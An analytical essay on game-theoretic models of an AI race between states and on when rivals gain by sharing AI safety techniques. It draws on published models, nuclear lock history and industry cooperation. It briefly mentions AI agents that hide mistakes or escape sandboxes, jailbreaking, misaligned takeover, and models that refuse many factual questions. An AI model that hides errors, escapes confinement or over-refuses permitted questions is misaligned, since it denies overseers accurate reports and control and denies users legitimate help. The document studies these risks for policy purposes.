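| What this state and its rival do | Value to this state | *e* = 0.1 | *e* = 0.35 | *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.95 − 0.475*e* | 0.903 | 0.784 | 0.475 |
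| This state races alone | 0.80 − 0.08*e* | 0.792 | 0.772 | 0.720 |
| This state holds back alone | 0.80 − 0.72*e* | 0.728 | 0.548 | 0.080 |
| Both race | 0.70 − 0.35*e* | 0.665 | 0.578 | 0.350 |

With an enmity of 1, the states are in a *prisoner's dilemma*, like the two arrested criminals in Keohane's example. If its rival holds back, a state gets 0.72 by racing and 0.475 by holding back. If its rival races, the state gets 0.35 by racing and 0.08 by holding back. Both therefore race and get 0.35, although each would get 0.475 if both held back.

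At 0.35, the two states are in a *trust dilemma*, or stag hunt. Each prefers to hold back if the other does, but to race if the other races. Two states that trust each other can both hold back without any penalty for cheating, while two that don't will race. At 0.1, each state does best by holding back even if it expects its rival to race.

Comparing the rows gives the boundaries. Against a rival that holds back, racing gains a state 0.395*e* − 0.15, which is positive when *e* is above about 0.38. Against a rival that races, it gains 0.37*e* − 0.10, which is positive when *e* is above about 0.27. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when *e* is above 0.38 and a trust dilemma when it is between 0.27 and 0.38. Below 0.27, restraint is best whatever the rival does.

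Even within the trust dilemma, the trust a state needs rises quickly as enmity increases. With an enmity of 0.3, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 26 per cent chance that its rival will. At 0.35, that chance must be at least about 72 per cent. A modest worsening of relations could therefore break an agreement even while both governments still preferred mutual restraint.

The thresholds also depend on how much speed a state gains by being reckless, so that gain matters as much as the hostility between the racers. If a lone racer won only 60 per cent of the time, the prisoner's dilemma would begin at an enmity of about 0.97 instead of 0.38.

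An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, places Washington and Beijing in the dangerous part of this range. It calls their position a "suicide region", where both know the technology is unsafe but each is more afraid of the other getting it first. On that view, warning either government about the danger would not be enough to stop it from racing.

### What both sides get if they hold back

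In this example, someone still builds the AI when both states hold back, and half the time it is the rival. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) consider a stricter kind of restraint, in which neither the United States nor China builds superintelligence.

They start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race. These advocates assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. For that to happen, it must arrive in a leap too sudden for others to match and must overcome the threat of nuclear retaliation. These advocates also assume that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival.

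Katzke and Futerman argue that if all this is true, racing is extremely dangerous. A rival that sees the leap coming has reason to attack the data centres before it happens. Secrecy doesn't solve this, because the rival keeps up if its spies can steal the research and has more reason to attack if they can't. A state that gets through this stage must then control a system stronger than any army, and its methods of control may not have kept pace with such fast progress. If the state succeeds, the few people in charge of the system could overthrow their own government.

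They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if neither builds superintelligence and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and the state it leaves behind gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so even inspections that miss a lot could be good enough. But the figures only illustrate the structure of the game, and the threshold is low because they make mutual restraint five times as good as winning.

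In another of their examples, by contrast, the United States decides to build superintelligence even though it sees a 10 per cent risk of losing control of it. If it doesn't build, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. It considers these two outcomes equally bad, which amounts to an enmity of 1. The argument for restraint then depends on the possibility of an agreement that lowers the 20 per cent chance.

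In the invented game, much depends on what happens when both states hold back. Suppose nobody builds the AI and life goes on much as before. Even with an enmity of 1, each state would keep to a deal to hold back if it valued that outcome at more than 0.72, the value of racing alone. A state that wanted only to survive might value it at nearly 1. A state that wanted to lead the world, or was counting on superintelligence to cure its people's diseases, might value it much lower and would still be in a prisoner's dilemma. The conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap* therefore relies heavily on the assumption that states mainly want security.

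It also requires that inspectors can recognise a superintelligence project. Katzke and Futerman expect such a project to look different from civilian AI because of its enormous data centres. That is doubtful when companies sell the same general-purpose models they use to speed up their own research.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium, but they reach this conclusion by allowing catastrophe to be much worse than defeat. In their model, a safe victory is worth 1, a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. A state either pauses, which removes the danger from its own AI, or races with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins. They base the 15 per cent on surveys of AI researchers.

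For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest with little luck, the paper's formulas give two thresholds. A mutual pause becomes stable when *C* is above about 1.6, meaning catastrophe is a good deal worse than losing. Above about 8.9, each state should pause even if the other races. On the enmity scale, where *e* equals *W*/(1 + *C*), these thresholds are about 0.39 and 0.10. The first is almost the same as in the invented game, but only by coincidence. Shrinking the winner's prize and making catastrophe seem worse have the same effect on the choice, since both lower *e*.

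When one state is ahead, there is a fourth possibility, in which the leader pauses and the other state races. Roussel and colleagues call this *subversion*. Suppose the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both states pause or both race. Subversion then occurs for values of *C* between about 1.4 and 3.6, because racing while the leader pauses raises the trailing state's chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports similar behaviour in an experiment with human players.

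The word "moratorium" is misleading here because someone still wins the race when both states pause. The pause is an agreement to develop superintelligence with perfect safety. Roussel and colleagues also say that uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible favours restraint, but in their equations somebody always builds it. The uncertainty only makes the winner depend more on luck. A state therefore gains less by cutting corners, which makes restraint more attractive.

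Their evidence that governments increasingly fear a catastrophe is also weak. It consists mostly of open letters, opinion polls, safety summits, new safety institutes and an executive order that Joe Biden signed in 2023 and Donald Trump revoked in 2025.

### Whether holding back alone reduces the danger

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) models a race in which a country makes no one safer by holding back once its rival has accelerated. Both countries suffer a harm, *c*, if either accelerates, and the harm is the same if both do. The second country can therefore improve its chance of winning by accelerating too, without adding to the harm. Once both are racing, neither ever has a reason to stop alone.

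Mutual restraint can also be stable, depending on the prize. The first country to build AGI gets *A*, the second gets *B*, and a country that holds back while its rival accelerates comes first with probability *x*. Accelerating against a restrained rival therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain exceeds *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which here has the structure of a trust dilemma.

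Suppose being first is worth 100, being second is worth 40 and *x* is 10 per cent. A country that accelerates alone then gains 0.4 × 60, or 24. If the shared loss is 15, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If the shared loss is 30, both can hold back as long as each expects the other to.

In this model, a state would never hold back against a racing rival, whatever the level of enmity. In the invented game, a state that minds losing only a little would hold back, because a second racer raises the chance of catastrophe from 20 to 30 per cent. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their results would change if two racers were more dangerous than one.

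They also assume that exactly one country is certain to build AGI, that the two countries face identical payoffs, and that both agree on the risks. The last assumption is probably the least realistic, given how much even specialists disagree.

### Whether the rival is bound to race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question the beliefs that make racing look sensible. They describe the case for racing as assuming that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it can dominate everyone else, that national security depends on who controls it, and that some other state is racing or soon will be. They grant all four assumptions for the sake of argument, then challenge the second and fourth.

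Even with all four in place, they think advocates of racing underestimate the danger. They list five ways in which AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm: a takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of obedient AI by whoever controls it, a preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems. These rest on different assumptions, so dismissing one gives little reason to dismiss the rest.

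By itself, this argument works only if the risk is high. In the invented game with an enmity of 1, the risk from a lone racer would have to be above 47 per cent, instead of 20, before a state preferred mutual restraint to racing alone. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner would dominate everyone, which lowers the enmity, and the two arguments are much stronger together. With an enmity of 0.5, a risk above 25 per cent would be enough.

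They concede that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but consider such certainty implausible because each state's choice affects the other's. The game tables leave out this influence because both sides choose simultaneously. Suppose instead that the rival sees this state's choice before making its own, and will certainly race if this state does. With an enmity of 1, holding back is then better than racing if it gives at least a 68 per cent chance that the rival will hold back too. This argument for holding back only helps a state that can see what its rival is doing and change course before it is too late.

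Analysts disagree about whether China is racing to AGI. CNAS finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but doesn't guide its strategy as it does Silicon Valley's, and may never do so. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as racing toward other kinds of progress because of constraints on their industry and the government's priorities. By contrast, Roussel and colleagues note that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a path to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion soon after a public call for a ban in October 2025. If Chinese leaders are mainly interested in other uses of AI, a model of two identical racers exaggerates the pressure on Washington, though an American rush to build AGI could change their minds.

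### Why the models disagree

The models give different answers largely because they describe different choices.

| | If both sides hold back | If only one side races | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman | Nobody builds superintelligence | The racer gains little, because war or loss of control may follow | Trust dilemma |
| Abraham and colleagues | One country builds AGI at lower risk | Both pay the full shared cost | Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma |
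| Roussel and colleagues | One state builds superintelligence safely | The danger depends on which state wins | A race, a trust dilemma, a pause by both, or a pause by the leader alone |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | States cooperate and AI develops more cautiously | The rival may respond by racing too | Racing serves nobody's interest |

None of the four models shows how much a real government fears defeat. Katzke and Futerman recall that the physicist Arthur Compton, facing the possibility that the first atomic test would vaporise the atmosphere, said it was better to accept Nazi slavery than take that chance. That implies an enmity below 1 even towards Nazi Germany. An official who expected a foreign victory to mean execution might have an enmity of 1 or higher. The two could accept every equation in these models, or in better ones, and still recommend opposite policies.

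### How incentives shift as one side nears success

In most of these models, each side chooses once, but real governments can change course during the race. CNAS divides the path to AGI into four phases: both superpowers are pursuing it, one is close to it, only one has it, and both have it.

**Both countries are pursuing AGI.** While AGI is still distant, the threat of retaliation can keep both countries to a deal. Abraham and colleagues model this with repeated rounds, in any of which AGI may arrive. In their prisoner's dilemma, accelerating alone gains a country 24 and the shared loss is 15. If any cheating leads both countries to accelerate from then on, the cheat gets its 24 only if AGI arrives before the other side responds. With a 10 per cent chance of that, the expected gain is 2.4, much less than the 15 it stands to lose. Restraint breaks down only when the chance of AGI arriving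 in the next round is above 62.5 per cent.

The calculation leaves out the profits earned in each round. If accelerating increases those profits, a country has a further reason to cheat. Each side can retaliate only if it notices what the other is doing, so a secret project would undermine the deal even at this early stage.

When one state is on the cusp, the gap between the two changes what each side wants. In the invented game, again with an enmity of 1, suppose the leader wins 90 per cent of the time if both states make the same choice, 98 per cent if only the leader races and 60 per cent if only the other state does. If the trailing state holds back, the leader prefers to hold back too, since that is worth 0.855 to it and racing is worth 0.784. The leader is nearly sure to win anyway, so racing mostly adds danger.

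If the leader holds back, however, racing is worth 0.32 to the trailing state and restraint only 0.095. The trailing state therefore races, and the leader races in response, although it would have preferred to slow down. With both states racing, the payoff is 0.63 for the leader and 0.07 for the trailing state.

The trailing state would also hold back if its own enmity were below 0.4, so a promise of decent treatment after the race would be especially valuable at this point. But Fearon's commitment problem would make that promise hard to believe.

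Sabotage may look better to the trailing state than racing. If it could wreck the leader's project and restart the race on equal terms, even an all-out race would then be worth 0.35 to it, up from 0.07. An attack would be worthwhile unless it had more than an 80 per cent chance of causing a ruinous war. The figures are invented, but they show how a state could reasonably consider an attack it knew to be extremely dangerous.

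A study from CNAS, an American think tank, advises the United States to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The options discussed include military strikes on Chinese data centres, according to *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026). Jacob Stokes, who wrote the study, considers strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, on the French-language site Developpez.

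If only one side has AGI, its rival's response depends on how quickly the owner can turn AGI into power. If the owner can do so almost at once, the rival has little time for anything except a desperate attack. If CNAS is right that dominance would not follow automatically, coming second is still worthwhile, and the rival will keep building its own AGI or try to steal the technology.

In *Racing to the precipice*, the race ends when the first AI is built, so only the winner's precautions matter. In reality, a second state might build or copy AGI with fewer precautions and lose control of it, which Roussel and colleagues list as a limitation of their own model. The leader's own caution would then not be enough to keep it safe, so it has a selfish reason to care how safely its rival works, and perhaps even to help.

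Once both governments have AGI, neither can be first, so the prize that drove the race is gone. Enmity may fall if each government finds that it can live with the other's AGI. But if AGI helps both develop superintelligence, a new race could begin from nearly level positions, where Roussel and colleagues find the temptation to race strongest.

CNAS warns that the phases might be hard to distinguish if nobody can tell exactly when AGI arrives. In *Racing to the precipice*, ignorance made the teams more careful because no team learned that it was behind. But a government that already suspects it is behind may react differently, and could attack a rival that is still years from success.

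## Sharing safety techniques with rivals

A developer that would suffer from a rival's accident has a selfish reason to help prevent it. Suppose an American company discovers that a common training method teaches AI agents to hide their mistakes. If a Chinese company uses the same method and loses control of an agent, Americans could be among the victims. A short message describing the flaw might prevent the accident, and the American company could send it without trusting the Chinese company or liking its government.

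How much a state gains by sharing a safety technique with a rival depends on its enmity towards that rival. A state might have a 60 per cent chance of building powerful AI first, and its rival a 40 per cent chance. The state's AI would work safely 80 per cent of the time and the rival's 70 per cent, but the state's technique would raise the rival's figure to 80 per cent. Sharing it has a 4 per cent chance (0.4 × 0.1) of turning a catastrophe into a safe victory for the rival. At an enmity of 0.5, that victory is worth 0.5 to the state, so sharing is worth 0.02.

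If the technique also improves the rival's AI, it may raise the rival's chance of winning. At an enmity of 0.5, each percentage point the rival gains lowers the state's payoff by 0.004, so sharing benefits the state as long as the rival gains less than five points. At 0.9, sharing adds only 0.004 to the state's payoff and each point the rival gains lowers it by 0.0072, so the limit is about half a point. At 1, the state gains nothing by sharing, even if the technique doesn't help the rival compete.

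### Techniques that help a rival compete

Some safety techniques also make AI more capable. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, gives the example of *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People judge a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. This discourages harmful answers, but it also makes the model better at following instructions, which is much of what customers pay for.

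A safety technique can help a rival even if it adds no new abilities to the rival's AI. A general won't give weapons to an AI that ignores one order in fifty, but if a shared technique fixes that fault, the general has a new weapon. In the calculation above, the technique turned a catastrophe into a safe victory for the rival. Here, the rival would have left the AI in the laboratory without the technique, so sharing it prevents no catastrophe and leaves the state that shared it worse off.

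The same problem arises within countries. In the coup scenarios that Davidson and colleagues describe, the plotter needs AI that reliably obeys him, so better methods for making AI obedient would help him too. Methods for detecting deception or shutting down a runaway system are less useful to a plotter than methods for making an AI follow any order from its owner.

Withholding a safety technique from a rival protects a government only if the rival would hold off on deploying AI until it had the technique. If the rival would put unreliable AI in charge of weapons anyway, for fear of falling behind, it is more dangerous without the technique. Models of racing suggest that rivals are most likely to do this when enmity is high, which is also when governments are least willing to help them.

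### Which research rivals could safely do together

Bucknall and colleagues compare areas of safety research by the risks that cooperation would bring. They use "cooperation" to include *coordination*, in which the parties pursue a common goal separately, as when 27 countries and the European Union endorsed a statement on AI at a meeting in Seoul. The term also includes *collaboration*, in which the parties work on the goal together, as when the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested an OpenAI model.

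Rivals already do much research together. American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries. In 2017, China overtook Britain as the main foreign source of co-authors for American researchers on AI safety, though most American work in the field has no foreign co-author. Governments have cooperated much less than academics or companies. The usual safeguards, such as checking a foreign partner's military links or lists of restricted exports, are not designed for the specific risks of AI safety research.

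Bucknall and colleagues identify four such hazards:

1. The research might advance AI capabilities worldwide, either because safety and capability go together or because a safer system is easier to put to use.
2. It might help the rival more than the sharer, which matters most to a country that thinks it is ahead.
3. It might expose secrets about other strategic technology. To study whether AI could attack a power grid, for example, researchers may have to describe the grid's weaknesses.
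4. It might give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a *backdoor*, or secret means of access, in software that both sides use.

They then apply these to four areas of research. The table gives an example of each area, the main concern about it and a way to reduce that concern.

| Area | Example | Main concern | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Confirming how much computing power a training run used | A partner hides a backdoor that lets it fake compliance | Develop the tools in public and pay people who find flaws |
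| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | A country bends the standard to favour its own companies | Write down only what all parties already know |
| Infrastructure | Building a shared computing cluster | A partner uses it to build dangerous AI, or tampers with it | Share testing software instead of computers |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks | The tests reveal secrets, or ways to get more out of a model | Test for false or biased answers instead |

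They favour verification and protocols. A verification tool usually confirms a claim already made, such as how many chips a data centre contains, so it need not reveal anything new about how to build AI. Rivals also have a special reason to develop these tools together, because each will trust a device more if its own engineers helped design it. The Open Skies Treaty solved a similar problem by letting countries fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so everyone knew in advance how much the flights could reveal.

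Verification still has risks. Inspectors who count chips may also learn how the building is guarded. Some methods of *formal verification*, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification, could uncover properties of the system that its developers didn't know about. These methods are also far from handling language models or complex agents.

Protocols carry even less technical risk, since they record existing knowledge and nobody needs access to anyone else's AI. Countries could agree on how to report incidents, when a model's risks become unacceptable, or how to protect *weights* (the numbers that store what a model has learned) without revealing their own security arrangements. The danger is political. Bucknall and colleagues describe how Chinese companies have pushed through international standards that suit them, which China can then enforce on foreign companies,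 though the researchers consider such misuse the exception.

They don't advise against cooperation on infrastructure or evaluations, and they think some projects in both areas carry little risk. But they assess only the risks of cooperating in each area, not the specific benefits, and the decision depends on both. For example, a common definition of an incident is safe to share partly because it does little by itself. A technique that reliably prevented loss of control would be far more valuable but also harder to share.

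### What to share first

The same comparison can be made for particular kinds of information, though the ranking below is a matter of judgement.

| Information | Benefit to everyone | Competitive cost to the sharer |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | High, because others can avoid the same failure | Low, apart from embarrassment and lawsuits |
| Test methods | High if developers act on the results | Low for tests of honesty, high for tests of dangerous skills |
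| Alignment methods | Potentially the highest of all | Moderate to high, because the rival's AI becomes more useful |
| Model internals | Low, except to inspectors and safety researchers | Very high, because the rival could copy the model |

Rivals can start by sharing incident reports, because a useful one can be very short. "Our agents found a way out of this kind of sandbox" is enough for another company to check its own, and the reporting company doesn't have to explain how it trained the agents. Any channel for AI incidents between Washington and Beijing would depend on this sort of information. Incident reports should omit instructions that an attacker could follow, at least until others have fixed the flaw.

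Test methods vary more in how safe they are to share. To find out whether a model could do something dangerous, testers have to draw out its best performance, and the techniques they use may also improve the model. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some products. A precise test of a model's skill at designing weapons also helps anyone who wants a model with that skill to measure their progress. Tests of whether a model lies to its users have neither drawback.

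Alignment methods are the hardest to judge, because the more beneficial ones are also riskier to share. Model internals, such as weights and training code, are the least suitable for sharing, because a rival could run the model, remove its safeguards and use it to catch up.

Nick Bostrom's 2017 paper on openness in AI development supports much of this ordering. He expected openness about safety techniques and goals to be good for both present and future people. He was more worried about openness about source code, science, and possibly capabilities, because it could narrow the gap between competitors just as advanced AI arrives, leaving the leader less room to slow down for safety.

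In the model from *Racing to the precipice*, a disclosure that cut the lead from 0.3 to 0.2 would lower the leader's safety level from 0.6 to 0.4 if the teams know each other's capabilities and have an enmity of 0.5.

### Why cheaper safety may not reduce the danger

Even sharing a pure safety technique with everyone can fail to make AI safer. People sometimes take more risks when they are protected, as when a cyclist rides faster because of a helmet. This is called *risk compensation*. It usually cancels only part of the benefit, but competition can make it much stronger.

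Suppose two companies each decide how capable to make their AI. A company's chance of winning the race is its share of their combined performance, and the chance that the winner's AI causes a catastrophe is its performance divided by 30. Each company has an enmity of 1, meaning it considers a safe win by its rival as bad as a catastrophe. In equilibrium, both aim for a performance of 10. Either could win more often by aiming higher, but the extra risk would outweigh the gain. The chance of catastrophe is 10/30, or 33 per cent.

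A researcher then gives both companies a technique that halves the risk at every level of performance, so the risk is now performance divided by 60. If both stayed at 10, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 17 per cent. But extra performance now adds less risk, so both aim for 20 and the chance returns to 33 per cent. Customers still get a much better AI, which may be worth having.

The result changes if something else limits performance. If a chip shortage keeps both companies from going above 12, for example, the technique lowers the chance of catastrophe to 12/60, or 20 per cent. A weaker technique that raised the divisor only from 30 to 36 would leave the chance at 33 per cent, because both companies would move from 10 to 12.

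Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe found the same pattern in a more general model, explained in Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance*. The benefit can disappear if developers can still trade safety for performance. If they have already reached the limit where more performance is prohibitively expensive, any safety improvement reduces the risk. Between these cases, small improvements may have no effect until safety becomes cheap enough for developers to reach that limit.

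In Modeling Cooperation's model, a safety improvement can even raise the total risk, but only if it applies at every level of performance and a particular formula decides who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. But the model is too optimistic because it omits the possibility that a safety breakthrough helps researchers find new ways to improve performance, which would move the limit and allow some risk compensation after all.

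In the model, safety techniques may help most when developers care little about safety, because such developers are already pushing performance as far as they can. This assumes they will use the techniques. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that financial incentives may lead reckless companies to reject even convincing safety research. If only cautious companies act on a warning, and it slows them down, reckless ones gain ground.

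These results support combining sharing with other measures. In the example with two companies, a binding limit on performance allows the technique to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Lower enmity reduces the risk even without a limit. At an enmity of 0.5, the companies would accept a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, with or without the technique.

### What sharing reveals about who is ahead

A company that reports that an agent escaped from a test also reveals that the agent was capable enough to escape. Rivals can therefore learn from safety information how advanced a developer is, and whether that makes the race safer depends on what they learn.

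*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies this by adding luck to the model in *Racing to the precipice*. Two states still trade safety for speed, but the one that performs better is now more likely to win rather than certain to. How much more likely depends on the race's *decisiveness*, *m*. If one state is ahead by 0.1 after accounting for the speed it gives up for safety, it has about a 55 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 2 and about an 88 per cent chance when *m* is 20.

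More decisive races are generally more dangerous, since cutting corners is more likely to change the result. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove this for states that don't know their rival's capability, except when the risk is already zero. For states that do know it, they prove only that a race decided entirely by performance is riskier than one decided almost entirely by luck.

Telling rivals about each other's capabilities has two opposite effects. If they learn they are far apart, both can relax, because the leader is fairly secure and the other state has little hope of catching up. If they learn they are close, both cut corners. The first effect is stronger when decisiveness is low, so openness about capabilities makes the race safer than if each state knew only its own. The second can be stronger when decisiveness and enmity are both high and capabilities vary widely enough. In one example,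 with an enmity of 0.9, the second effect becomes stronger when *m* reaches 6, where a lead of 0.1 gives about a 65 per cent chance of winning.

Accurate information about a rival's progress can calm a race or start one, as two Cold War examples illustrate. In 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles in a hurry. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information would have shown this large gap and might have prevented the rush. But when the launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 showed the Americans that the Soviets were slightly ahead, the space race began.

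These cases show how the mechanism could work, but they are weak evidence that it is common, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations. The researchers also had to infer decisiveness from how confident scientists and officials sounded. For AI, their result suggests that disclosing capabilities is safer early, while luck still matters a great deal, than near the end of a close race.

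In the basic model, only the winner's precautions matter. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser can cause the disaster, for example through a failed test. Both states then choose less safety if neither knows its own capability. At an enmity of 1, if the two sides' precautions count equally, each chooses half the safety level it would choose if only the winner's counted, provided that level was below the maximum. A state that cuts its own safety by one point now lowers the overall level by only half a point, so its carelessness harms it less. A rival therefore has less reason to take precautions in the situation where they matter most to the other state.

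A leader might persuade a rival to hold back by sharing knowledge. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which the lagging state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear energy and checks that they aren't making weapons. Such a deal can hold without outside enforcement. But when the rewards for leading are high, it can prevent a race only if the gap between the states is neither too small nor too large. This is plausibly because a state close behind would rather try to win, while a leader far ahead has little need to offer anything.

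The effect of sharing also depends on what the leader shares. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a lagging rival won't use a risky technology until it catches up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the lagging one isn't very capable. Information that helped it catch up would therefore remove a reason for its caution. This restraint is less dependable when the rivals are highly hostile and the lagging one is more capable.

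### Locks for nuclear weapons

The best-known example of a country helping its enemy with safety involves the locks on nuclear weapons. These locks, called *permissive action links*, prevent anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. The United States began fitting them in the early 1960s, when it kept many nuclear weapons in Europe and worried that a rogue officer, an ally or a thief might use one.

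An unauthorised Soviet launch would have been just as dangerous to Americans as an unauthorised American one. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding describes how the United States shared the basic design of the locks with the Soviet Union. Both countries could see the benefit of preventing an accidental war, and the early locks were simple enough that the Americans could explain them without revealing their codes or how their warheads worked.

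Sharing nuclear weapon locks with rivals became harder as the locks improved. The first were little more than combination locks attached to a weapon. Later versions were part of the weapon's electronics and could disable it if somebody entered too many wrong codes. Nobody could explain how to install one without revealing a good deal about the warhead around it. When China asked for help with such locks in the 1990s, the Clinton administration refused, fearing that helping would reveal too much about American weapons.

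Ding's explanation is based on *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people acquire through experience and find hard to write down. An engineer can describe a simple lock in a speech or a drawing. But engineers from both countries may have to work side by side to fit a complex lock that nobody can bypass and that still lets the weapon work when it should. The helping country may then reveal secrets by accident. The country receiving help has to show its own weapons to a rival, and may fear that the rival will build in a way to disable them. Political will is enough to share a simple technology, but sharing a complex one also requires scientists who have learned to trust each other.

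The trust that rivals need to share safety techniques takes years to build and can disappear quickly. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that the two countries began cooperating on nuclear science, power and safety after their political opening in the early 1970s. The United States led in every area, and China was eager to learn. In the 1990s, their weapons laboratories worked together on protecting nuclear material from theft. This work collapsed at the end of the decade, after a US congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

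Some AI safety techniques resemble the early locks because they are easy to explain. For example, a researcher can explain in a paragraph that a certain kind of training encourages a model to cheat. Other techniques resemble the later locks, because a method that works on one company's model may need months of adjustment on another's by people who can inspect its training. AI has one advantage over nuclear hardware, since researchers can publish working code as well as a description. This reduces the need for tacit knowledge but makes the technique available to everyone.

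### Sharing between AI companies

Sharing is easier for companies than for hostile states, because companies have a common legal system, hire each other's staff and often use the same software. Even so, they have mostly shared the kinds of information near the top of the ranking.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. *OpenAI and Anthropic share findings from joint safety evaluation* (2025) describes tests for misalignment, instruction following, false statements and *jailbreaking*, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. Each company relaxed some of its outer safeguards for the other but did not share its models' weights. The tests still produced useful comparisons. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's own reasoning models answered more of the questions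 but made more mistakes.

Anthropic and OpenAI kept competing. Shortly before they published the results, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to its Claude models, accusing OpenAI's staff of breaking its terms of service. It said it would still allow access for safety evaluations. Companies can therefore deny a rival general access while still allowing safety testing, at least when an outsider can run the tests without seeing how the model works.

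The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has a more permanent arrangement. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new capabilities in advanced AI. This lets one company warn the others about a new way of bypassing safeguards before attackers try it on them. The members do not have to share their training methods with each other.

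Companies that cooperate against a shared danger can also cooperate against their competitors. Analytics Insight reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are working together to stop others from copying their models, by monitoring use more closely and limiting large numbers of queries. This may keep dangerous abilities from spreading to developers with weaker safeguards. It also protects the three companies' profits and could make work harder for small companies that depend on their models.

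The companies now cooperate partly through common protocols of the kind that Bucknall and colleagues favour. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that six rival American companies signed voluntary safety commitments in September 2026. The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

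Warnings about cyberattacks are also fairly easy to share. In August 2026, a group of companies published an open letter predicting that attackers would use AI to launch more attacks, and more complicated ones, in the coming months, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. A general warning gives attackers little help. Deciding what to publish about a specific, unfixed weakness is harder.

### The cryptography warning of December 2026

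Anthropic and OpenAI faced that decision in late 2026. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement.

They disclosed that the weaknesses existed but said these posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American standards for *post-quantum cryptography*, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. They urged everyone to switch to those standards and said they would move their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. They did not name the vulnerable algorithms, publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries. They also restricted access to the findings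 and strengthened safeguards to stop their models from helping others develop similar attacks.

Anthropic had been much more open a few months earlier. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gave details of two attacks. One significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so other researchers could learn from the details without putting anyone's data at risk, whereas the December findings concerned cryptography that people still relied on.

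Withholding the method did little harm to defenders in this case. A bank can replace vulnerable cryptography without knowing how an attack works, but an attacker needs the method. The Soviet Union could likewise use the idea behind the early nuclear locks without learning how American warheads worked. Many alignment problems are different, because a developer may be unable to fix a flaw in its own model without understanding the method that exposed it.

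Even partial disclosure could help rivals, who would learn that there was a weakness worth looking for. The companies answered that American laboratories were not the only ones doing research, and that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how a week of conflicting warnings had already confused even cybersecurity experts, while the prices of Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged. Earlier that week, Anthropic had reported a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption. Independent cryptographers said the attack wasn't practical, but it cast doubt on the standards that everyone was supposed to adopt.

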